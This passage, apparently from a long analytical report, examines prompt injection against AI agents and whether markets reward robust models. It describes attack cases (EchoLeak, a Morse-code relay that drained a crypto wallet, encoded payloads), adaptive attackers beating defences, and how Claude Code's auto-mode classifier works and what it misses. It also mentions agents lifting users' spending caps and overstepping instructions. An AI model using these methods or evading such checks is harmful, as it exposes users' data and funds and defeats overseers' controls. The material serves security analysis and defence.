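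Ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios make 1,290 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success would be (1 − *p*)^1290. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.23%, so at the usual 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above that. If 10,000 agents visited a hostile page, a rate of 0.23% would still mean about 23 hijacked agents.

But failures cluster by scenario here, as they did in earlier tests. Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed about 48 times, all in 11 scenarios. Ten attempts on one scenario provide much less evidence than ten attempts spread across ten scenarios, so it is safer to count scenarios. With auto mode, attackers broke none of the 129 scenarios, which is compatible, at the same confidence, with up to 2.3% of scenarios being breakable. In the 11 scenarios that attackers broke without safeguards, about 44% of attempts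 succeeded. If breakable scenarios with auto mode behave the same way, the true success rate could be as high as about 1% (2.3% × 44%).

| Assumption | Highest attack success rate that zero successes allow |
|---|---|
| All 1,290 attempts independent | About 0.23% |
| Failures cluster as they did without safeguards | About 1% |
| Attempts in a breakable scenario always succeed | About 2.3% |

Once the safeguards are on, the test also can't distinguish the models, and its results reflect auto mode rather than the model inside it. One of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with auto mode and none against Opus 5, a difference that could easily be chance. In September, one of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5 with auto mode, and none against three other models.

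All these limits assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, and no statistical formula covers a new kind of attack. Anthropic says it generated the attacks for the September browser test against Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. Rehberger's malicious archive got past auto mode in a coding agent rather than a browser, but he chose his own method of attack, which the testers' scenarios would not have included.

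### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Computer security has a long history of defences that worked until somebody tried to break them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues applied this lesson to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences used special wording in the prompt, additional training, filters on the model's input or output, or a secret test hidden in the prompt to detect tampering.

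The researchers then attacked each defence with methods adapted to it. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated several hostile texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and wrote new variations on the best ones. They did this with mathematical optimisation, with reinforcement learning, and with a language model that searched for better wording. They also recruited more than 500 people to attack the defences in an online contest. The attacks got past all 12 defences, with success rates above 90% for most.

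The study supports the claim that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it. It doesn't show that every defence is useless. The 12 defences it tested were mostly academic designs, some aimed only at jailbreaks, and none was the full set of protections that a large company runs today. The attackers also had generous computing budgets and didn't have to worry about being detected. A defence can still be worth having if it makes each successful attack take more effort.

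For commercial models, the nearest equivalent is the stronger attacker that Gray Swan built after the July results. Gray Swan trained this version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, though on the same 40 coding scenarios it uses for testing. Anthropic published the stronger attacker's results in September, alongside the older one's. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reasoned before acting.

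| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's July rate of 0.56% in coding came from about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. That is a precise estimate, but only for the older attacker. A newer attacker reached 91%, far outside any margin of error around the July rate. Probes cut the rate to 18%, at which the attacker needs five or six tries on average, and with 200 attempts per scenario it still broke all 40 scenarios.

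Anthropic regards the new test as a stress test and again argues that real attackers lack such advantages. But as with email, anyone can set up their own copy of a coding agent and practice attacking it.

Sonnet 5's row shows a weakness in adding layers of defense. Probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that otherwise succeeded against Opus 5. The same share would have cut Sonnet 5's rate from 19.47% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. The attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 may also be the ones the probes miss, or the probes may work differently on different models. A company can't multiply its layers' failure rates to estimate their combined rate unless it has checked that the layers fail independently. Anthropic says the probes and the action classifier do so because they act at different points, which is plausible but would need its own test.

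### A safeguard that made hijacking easier

The September figures also combine results from more than one model. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from using its strongest models for hacking, and when one is triggered, an older model answers instead. For cybersecurity that model is Opus 4.8, which attackers hijacked so often in the browser. Many injected instructions in a coding test presumably look like hacking, so the switch tends to happen when the agent is under attack.

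With the older attacker, Opus 4.8 served 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. With the stronger attacker, it served about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack was on a request it served. Dividing the overall attack success rate of 56.87% by that share suggests that attacks succeeded on about nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 served. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

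That last result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack. The classifier had already removed the attacks that looked most like hacking, and those may have been the strongest. Opus 4.8 also can't account for all of Opus 5's failures, since Anthropic says some attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Even if Opus 4.8 again answered 57% of Opus 5's requests and failed on every one, attacks would still have succeeded on roughly four-fifths of the requests that Opus 5 handled alone.

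On the Gray Swan benchmark, the switch to Opus 4.8 did no measurable harm because that model resists those attacks well. The switch matters against stronger attackers, and Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. For now, a customer who pays for Fable 5.1 may get Opus 4.8's weaker resistance during a strong attack.

### Whether commercial pressure caused the gains

The timing fits the argument that customers force companies to defend their models against attackers. Companies started selling agents widely in 2025, and within about a year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released models that resist known attacks much better than their predecessors. Several laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, helped design the scenarios for the public contest. Companies would probably not pay skilled people to expose their models' weaknesses if they expected no benefit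 from resistance.

If pressure from buyers were strong, however, companies selling to the same buyers should end up with similar products. In July 2026 an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Such a gap could last a while even in a market that punishes weak products, because training takes time. The gap had narrowed by September, when the success rate against Astra was 8.5%, less than twice the rate for Opus 5. OpenAI may have improved because it feared losing customers or because adversarial training had become good enough to copy, and the scores fit both explanations.

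Customer demand is a weaker explanation for differences between models from the same company. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 share a maker and its reputation, yet browser attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 went on sale although each was easier to hijack than earlier models on at least one test. Neither company appears to have made resistance a condition of release, as it might have if large customers had insisted. The eight weeks between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were also a short time for lost sales to change a training programme. Anthropic probably already had a method that worked, since Sonnet 5 came out before Opus 5 and had most of the improvement.

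Safeguards around a model can make an agent harder to hijack even if the model itself doesn't improve. Attackers hijacked Anthropic's browser agent built on Opus 4.8 in 0.08% of attempts with auto mode, compared with 31.5% for the model alone. Anthropic could therefore sell that agent with little commercial reason to retrain the model, which is roughly what one would expect from the case for limiting agents. It has a stronger reason to improve the model for businesses that build their own agents on its models. They don't automatically get auto mode, so much of their protection depends on the model's own resistance.

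## Do attacks and buyers penalise firms with weak agents?

Attackers succeed far more often against some models than others, but a company with a weaker model loses little business unless criminals exploit the weakness and customers notice. Researchers have shown many times that attacks can work on products. Hostile text found on the web shows that somebody is trying, though such text is still rare. A confirmed theft or leak gives customers a reason to complain or leave, but very few have been confirmed.

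### Demonstrations on products people use

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee one email and make Copilot leak internal data when it later drew on that email to answer a question. The employee didn't have to click anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and got around its removal of links. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft says that no attacker accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

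Manus, a general-purpose agent that can connect to Gmail, could already recognise simple attacks, and it warned the user when Salt Labs sent it an email with a hidden instruction. The researchers then disguised harmless code in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code on its server while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it can no longer be exploited (TechRadar, *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*).

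In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude's extension starts any of nine built-in tasks in response to a click, but it didn't check that the click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who let Claude act without asking, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. No planted text misled the model, so this wasn't prompt injection, and a more robust model would not have prevented it. Customers whose mail is stolen are unlikely to care about the difference, so a company that wants to keep them has to fix ordinary software bugs as well as train its model.

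Some demonstrations also cast doubt on the limits companies put around agents, such as spending caps, which protect an account only if the agent can't change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that nine of ten leading models tested by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps.

Researchers choose what to attack, so their successes don't show how often criminals succeed. Companies' response times are more informative. xAI learned in June 2026 that a web page with encrypted instructions could make Grok send a user's chats to an attacker, and Grok was still leaking data when Ars Technica reported the flaw in August. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) also reports that another attack had made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password that same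 week. Microsoft had needed about four months to fix EchoLeak, so xAI's delay was not unusual. But a company that expected to lose customers over such a flaw would probably have fixed it before the press reported it.

### Hostile text on the public web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. It used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, mostly static and in English. Google first searched for phrases common in prompt injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote these phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to classify whether the text belonged to the page or looked out of place, and people checked the remaining cases.

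Many of the genuine injections were pranks, or notes telling assistants how to summarise the page. Others asked assistants to recommend a business or tried to drive AI crawlers away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. Some pages told agents to delete all the files on the user's machine, though Google thought this was unlikely to work. Google saw little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

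Google also reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them in a year. Google gave no counts, though, and a rise from a small base, such as from 25 pages to 33, could easily be chance.

Forcepoint, a security company, published its own findings the same week, which included attempted fraud. One page contained full details of a PayPal transaction and instructions for agents that can make payments, and another steered payments to a donation link. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), but Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign that attackers share tools.

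The best figures come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion addresses in the October 2025 snapshot. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators placed 80.6% of them, often in parts of the page that visitors never see. People posting material such as job advertisements on other people's sites placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8%. The most common template told the model to return random numbers.

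Khodayari and colleagues then tested how 13 models responded to such pages. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate fell to 0.2–1.1%.

So the typical author of an injection seems to be a site owner who objects to AI crawlers, and who rarely succeeds. Large companies have used the method too. Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions, as a measure against abuse. In December 2026 it said it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

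These searches are better at finding crude attacks than good ones. In the larger dataset, which Khodayari and colleagues compiled, 99% of injections tried to override the model's task directly, but the researchers had searched for phrases that do this. The fake staff-restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT half the time read like a colleague's note, so a search for such phrases could well have missed it. Web archives also leave out private email, most social media and any page that shows its trap only to an AI agent, as Ayush Paul's did.

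Later reports point to more serious intent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites whose hidden text tried to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

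### Confirmed thefts

The clearest theft took place in May 2026 and involved two AI systems, Grok and Bankr's bot. Bankr trades cryptocurrency on plain-language instructions and automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. An attacker got Grok to decode a message in Morse code and repeat it in a public reply to Bankr's bot. The message was an order to transfer money, and the bot sent the attacker tokens worth about $200,000. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that Bankr's developer said 80% of the money had come back, which leaves a loss of about $40,000.

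Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* places the attack between direct and indirect injection, since the attacker wrote to Grok directly but used it to reach Bankr's agent. The robbed wallet belonged to Grok's own account, not to an ordinary customer. Bankr had once blocked orders in Grok's replies but left the block out of its latest agent. After the theft it added one again, which needed no change to either model.

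Two weeks later Bankr said an attacker had accessed 14 wallets and promised to repay the losses. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot, and linked three addresses holding $440,000 to the attacker. But one victim, Austen Allred, saw no sign of a login to his Bankr account, which suggested that the thief had obtained the wallet's private keys some other way and had not exploited the bots. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches* (2026) reports both accounts.

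A ChatGPT user lost far more in June 2026 without any known prompt injection. He asked where to exchange one cryptocurrency token for another, and the answer linked to a fake site. He approved unlimited spending there and lost about $2.1 million, according to Exame's *ChatGPT recomenda site falso de criptomoedas* (2026). A model that checked its links more carefully might have prevented the loss, though training against planted instructions might not have.

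All three cases involved cryptocurrency, which may reflect how such losses become known more than where attackers strike. Blockchains are public, so anyone can follow the stolen tokens. If an agent forwards a confidential contract, only the victim and the AI company have records of it, and neither has much reason to publish them.

Surveys of security breaches don't settle whether attacks penalise firms with weak agents. IBM's 2026 report on the cost of data breaches puts the average loss from a prompt injection attack on an organisation's AI systems at $5.89 million, but the average doesn't show how many cases it is based on. About one in five organisations in the study reported some kind of attack on their AI models or applications. The study covers only organisations that had already had a breach, so the share among all companies is presumably much lower. Of the organisations with an AI-related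 breach, 92% lacked proper access controls, which suggests that many of them could have reduced their losses without a better model. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, more than through stolen credentials, and its headline findings don't include prompt injection.

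Spread over a million users, the confirmed theft of $200,000 is 20 cents each, so if there were no other losses, customers would have almost no reason to pay for robustness. If true losses were a hundred times larger, they would come to $20 each, which is noticeable next to a $240 annual subscription. Unconfirmed losses could be large, because a hijacked agent can conceal what it did, but nobody has shown that they are.

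Google has a simpler explanation for the small number of serious attacks. Attackers considered injection exotic and difficult, and even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out the harmful task reliably. Google expects more and better attacks now that models are more capable and criminals can use agents to automate their own work. On this account, early agents' unreliability protected their users, and agents become more useful to thieves as they get better at tasks such as paying bills.

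### Buyers who cannot see quality

Even heavy losses would put little pressure on a company if buyers couldn't tell its agent from a safer one. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analyses this problem using second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half, the lemons, are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will offer at most the average, $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so buyers realise that only lemons are left and offer $1,000. The good cars go unsold, although buyers would have paid $2,000 for a car they knew was good.

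Ross Anderson applied the argument to software in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Buyers have no reason to believe a vendor's claim that its product is secure, so they refuse to pay extra for protection, and the vendor has no reason to invest in it.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose a user loses an average of $15 a month with a weak agent and $5 with a robust one. Suppose also that robustness costs the company $4 a month per customer. If buyers could tell the agents apart, they would pay up to $10 a month more for the robust one, so building it would be profitable. If they can't, they pay the same for both, and a company that invests in robustness is $4 a month worse off per customer. Companies then sell weak agents, and they and their customers are together $6 a month worse off per customer than they would be with robust agents.

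This weakens the earlier estimate of how much customers' caution pushes a company to improve security. That estimate assumed customers knew how risky each product was, in which case the company effectively bore 55% of the losses, 10% through refunds and 45% through customers' caution. If customers know only the average risk of five equally popular agents, one company's improvement lowers that average by only a fifth of the reduction in its own risk. The company then bears 10% through refunds and 9% through lower prices, a total of 19%, which is below the 28% at which the $500,000 improvement paid for itself.

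Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help a market escape this trap. Guarantees are scarce here, given the caps and disclaimers in the companies' terms. Google, like OpenAI, doesn't promise that prompt injection will go away. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". These warnings are honest, but buyers can't use them to choose between products and need comparable test results instead.

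### What companies disclose

In spring 2026 VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about their models' resistance to injection, and no two used the same measure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four ways of using the model, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered one. Google claimed better resistance but gave no number. Meta had tested its separate guardrail software, which cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. Disclosure has improved since then, partly because companies now test their rivals' models.

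| Company | Own figures in spring 2026 | Figures available by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | Similar tests, plus a stronger attacker for coding |
| OpenAI | Connectors to outside services, against known attacks only | Results against its own attacker, and the Gray Swan benchmark |
| Google | None | Gray Swan benchmark for a Gemini model, published by Anthropic |
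| Meta | Guardrail software only | Gray Swan benchmark for Muse Spark, published by Anthropic |

Anthropic disclosed the most, which made its model look the worst. It reported a 31.5% failure rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser, more than eight times the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic used an attacker that adapts to the model and OpenAI used attacks it already knew, but a hurried buyer might have concluded that OpenAI's model was far safer. When both models later faced the same Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded almost four times as often against GPT-5.5 as against Opus 4.8, though the benchmark has its own biases and doesn't test the browser separately.

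Economic theory gives a reason to expect that companies won't stay silent about their results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that sellers with good products will reveal their quality, because buyers assume the worst of those who don't. The company with the best results publishes first. Buyers then assume every silent company is worse than it is, so the next best publishes to set itself apart, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain by publishing. This requires a test that buyers understand and trust, and buyers who notice when a result is missing. There was no common test in spring 2026. The Gray Swan benchmark now partly fills the gap, and OpenAI reported it for GPT-6 Astra even though the model scored worse than several Claude models, which suggests that the process may have begun.

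Buyers still need to know which figure applies to them. With Anthropic's safeguards, the browser rate for Opus 4.8 in the spring was 0.5%, but a business that builds its own agent on the model doesn't get those safeguards automatically. VentureBeat advises buyers to have the vendor confirm in writing which figure covers their use. It also recommends adding two clauses to requests for proposals, the documents companies use to invite bids. One would require the vendor to have tested the model against an attacker that adapts, and the other that someone outside the company has tried to break it. Such clauses would give a robust model a direct commercial advantage, but this advice is weak evidence that many buyers have adopted them.

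### What buyers have done

Some buyers pay for protection, though often not from the company that sells the model. In a VentureBeat survey of 100 technical decision-makers, 34.7% said their organisations had bought dedicated defences such as prompt filters. The others either hadn't or couldn't confirm it, and most of them had no clear plan to buy any. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about a quarter to over two-fifths. Customers who buy a separate filter care about attacks, but their money goes to the filter's maker, and the AI company gains little from improving its model.

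Others block agents altogether. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now, citing prompt injection and other risks, such as employees' data flowing to the browser's maker. Such a ban costs every seller revenue, so it could push the whole industry to improve. But it gives no advantage to a company with a safer browser unless a buyer's security team makes an exception for it.

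When Anthropic introduced its browser extension in August 2025, it admitted only 1,000 subscribers because of the risk of prompt injection. It opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan about three months later. OpenAI released its Atlas browser to the public in October, while Anthropic was still testing. Caution delayed Anthropic's wider release in a new market, and there is no public sign that customers rewarded the company for it.

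No company appears to have publicly lost a large contract because outsiders could hijack its agent. This is weak evidence that it never happens, since businesses seldom explain why they changed supplier. In January 2026, seven months after Aim Labs disclosed the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft told investors that it had 15 million paid seats for the product and that sales of new seats had more than doubled in a year. Customers may have reasoned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it. Many also buy Copilot because they already use Word and Outlook, so switching to a rival would be expensive even if they were worried.

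Buyers also can't react to flaws they never hear about. When a company repairs an agent it hosts, customers have nothing to install, so a company that pays a researcher for a report can fix the flaw without telling them. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and could have repaired EchoLeak quietly, but it gave the flaw a public identifier. Salt Labs itself published its findings on Manus. Companies that publish their flaws look less secure than those that don't, just as Anthropic's detailed test results made its model look worse than OpenAI's.

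Consumers seem to respond mainly by limiting what they hand over. A 2026 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by TechRadar, found that 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email and 20% to their financial accounts. Some of those who withheld access to their financial accounts may see no use for an agent that handles money. If fear of theft explains much of the difference, companies are already losing sales because of prompt injection. But a company that makes its agent safer will win those sales only if customers can verify that it is safer.

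## Do limits on agents cost too much usefulness to last?

Users can set their own limits on an agent, such as giving it access to their email but not their bank account. If limits barely reduce an agent's usefulness, companies can keep them and put off building robust models. If limits make agents much less useful, users will switch them off or move to a rival that has fewer, and protection will depend on the model again. The best evidence comes from coding agents, where users have steadily been turning off approval prompts.

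### How much access people already give

The most detailed consumer figures come from the Menlo Ventures report that TechRadar quotes, *2026: The State of Consumer AI*.

| Consumers have given agents access to | Share |
|---|---|
| Email | 36% |
| Web browsers | 33% |
| Messaging apps | 31% |
| Cloud storage | 29% |
| Calendars | 27% |
| Health apps | 23% |
| Financial accounts | 20% |

Menlo appears to have surveyed more than 5,000 US adults, according to *Yapay zekâ artık para da kazandırıyor*, an article in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya. But Menlo's percentages are unlikely to be shares of all adults, because *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a survey of 7,675 people in which only 8% of US adults used agentic AI. If Menlo's percentages describe only agent users, about 3% of adults have given an agent access to their email and under 2% to their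 financial accounts. If they describe everyone who uses AI, roughly 64% of adults by Dünya's figures, then about 23% of adults have given an agent access to their email, almost three times the share who say they use agents at all. In either case, people gave agents access to their financial accounts a little over half as often as to their email.

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and gains if agents look popular. Its separate report on business spending, *2026* (2026), appeared under a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock-market listing.

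Far more people say they are willing to use agents than actually use them. Rijo's headline figure, from the agency Channel V Media, is that 40% of Americans would let agents act for them, but only 18% of people in the large survey called agents a good idea. The National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* mentions surveys in which people were reluctant to let agents read email, move money or shop alone.

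Employees often connect AI tools at work without asking the IT department. Material Security's *Workspace Risk Index* examined 159 organisations in August 2026 and found that most apps their staff had connected to Google accounts had deep access to files and email. Kiteworks' *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved* reports on a survey by the password company 1Password of 1,000 security and engineering professionals at large US firms. In it, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and 47% had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions buried in a page, document, email or tool result.

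If the 47% is right, hijacking is far more common than the few confirmed thefts suggest. But an unintended action can be trivial, respondents had to judge the cause for themselves, and all three companies sell security products.

Developers are also building tools that let agents do more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The share that can change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65%. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. AISI also reports rapid growth in tools that carry out financial actions, and a shift towards tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

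### Why approval prompts wear out

An approval prompt takes a second to answer but can hold up an agent for much longer. Suppose a coding task raises 30 prompts and the user checks the screen every ten minutes. Each prompt waits five minutes on average, so the agent is idle for two and a half hours in total. To avoid the delay, the user can watch the screen constantly, which defeats the purpose of delegating, or let the agent act without asking.

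Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without an approval prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts bypassed.

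Users who still see permission prompts accept nearly all of them. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% when it first described auto mode and 97% in August. This doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they do object when asked about what they want done.

An earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic interpreted this as a gradual accumulation of trust. It also noted that Claude Code asks for every approval by default, so some users may just have got round to changing the setting (text reproduced in The Greek Courier's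 *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). People who dislike unsupervised agents may also have stopped using Claude Code before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if no one's trust had grown.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, particularly when something seemed unusual (Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*). Interrupting is a sensible way to catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but it works less well against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can do damage and still report that all went well.

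### An experiment on dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

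Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that the classifier had allowed, so having both check every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers guarding their own code might do better. Anthropic also had a product decision to defend. But nobody had disguised the commands in the test. An attacker would, and the forged invoice with a genuine supplier's name would be harder to spot than any of them.

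### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic built the feature because of approval fatigue. Users could avoid approval prompts by setting up a sandbox, which was safe but had to be configured for each new capability, or by turning off every check. Anthropic wanted an option between the two.

1. Tools that only read, such as file search, run without a check, and so do actions the user has specifically allowed. Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
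2. The agent may edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those edits.
3. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which is a separate language model.
4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, it reasons through the case and decides again.
5. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

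The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but no web pages or files and none of the agent's explanations. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the classifier receives only the user's request and an upload of passwords that the user didn't ask for, so the attacker's excuse can't influence it. The drawback is that the classifier's input sometimes doesn't show where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

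### What it misses and what it wrongly blocks

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft.

| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data theft missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

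The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 and roughly tripled the misses. Anthropic could have kept the stricter version, but many users would have gone back to switching off the checks if they wrongly blocked one in every dozen actions. So a limit that people will tolerate misses more than the strictest one available, and this is one of the few published measurements of how much more.

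The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the code's history.

Because auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks are mistakes when dangerous actions are rare. If ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous, it stops about eight of them and blocks 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six are wrong. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a mistaken block. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a block.

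Anthropic later asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier, then strengthened it against the attacks that had worked. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Some of the freedom that users now give Claude Code depends on better models as well as on auto mode, the new check. In a browser test that Anthropic commissioned, only 0.09% of attacks on its latest models succeeded even with all checks switched off, although the testers had tuned the attacks on an older model.

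### How permissions have changed

Claude Code began by asking users to approve each command. In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, which it said cut approval prompts by 84% in its own use. Auto mode followed in 2026 as an option, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers had to turn it on themselves at first, so that their administrators had time to review it.

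The change loosened the limits for users who had been answering prompts. Users who had set a different default kept it unless they chose to switch, so those who had been running Claude Code without checks could continue. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Anthropic also added actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside service. In this case users weakened the limit themselves, without any need for competition between companies. Anthropic responded with a limit that interrupted them less, and it now pays to run the classifier for subscribers.

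OpenAI's browser agent gained access more gradually. Operator, launched in January 2025, worked in a remote browser, handed control to the user for passwords and card details, and declined banking transactions. Its successor that July, ChatGPT agent, could also run code and read a user's connected email, but it still refused bank transfers and asked before making purchases. By June 2026 ChatGPT had personal finance and shopping features, both of which Lockdown Mode turns off. Access had widened on the ordinary setting, and the tighter limits had become optional.

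Anthropic barred its browser extension from financial sites when testing began, and later opened the extension to more subscribers partly because it had made progress against prompt injection. The argument that firms must build for attackers predicts this sequence, since better resistance allows wider access. With Claude Code, however, Anthropic justified the new default mainly by showing how badly the old one had protected people.

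Anthropic also says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review). Keen users probably adopted it first, so auto mode may have caused only part of the difference, but even a small part could matter. In the earlier example, a product earned $24 million a year and a more robust model cost $500,000. If auto mode caused a tenth of the 25%, returning to prompts would cut output by about 2.4%. If income fell in proportion, the company would lose about $585,000, more than the cost of the more robust model.

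### Limits that have held

Companies that make agents have been slowest to relax the limits on moving money, and one reason may be that few people were asking them to. EMARKETER reported that shopping made up only 10% of what people used Perplexity's Comet agent for in its first months, so a company that kept its agent away from payments gave up little. The growth in financial tools suggests that this will change, but there has not yet been heavy demand to lift the ban on bank transfers.

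Other limits have lasted because users benefit from them. Approving a plan lets a programmer correct a misunderstanding before the agent spends an hour on it, which explains why people still read plans and reject so many. The rule against uploading passwords almost never blocks legitimate work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Reviewers have few such decisions to make and a strong reason to read each one.

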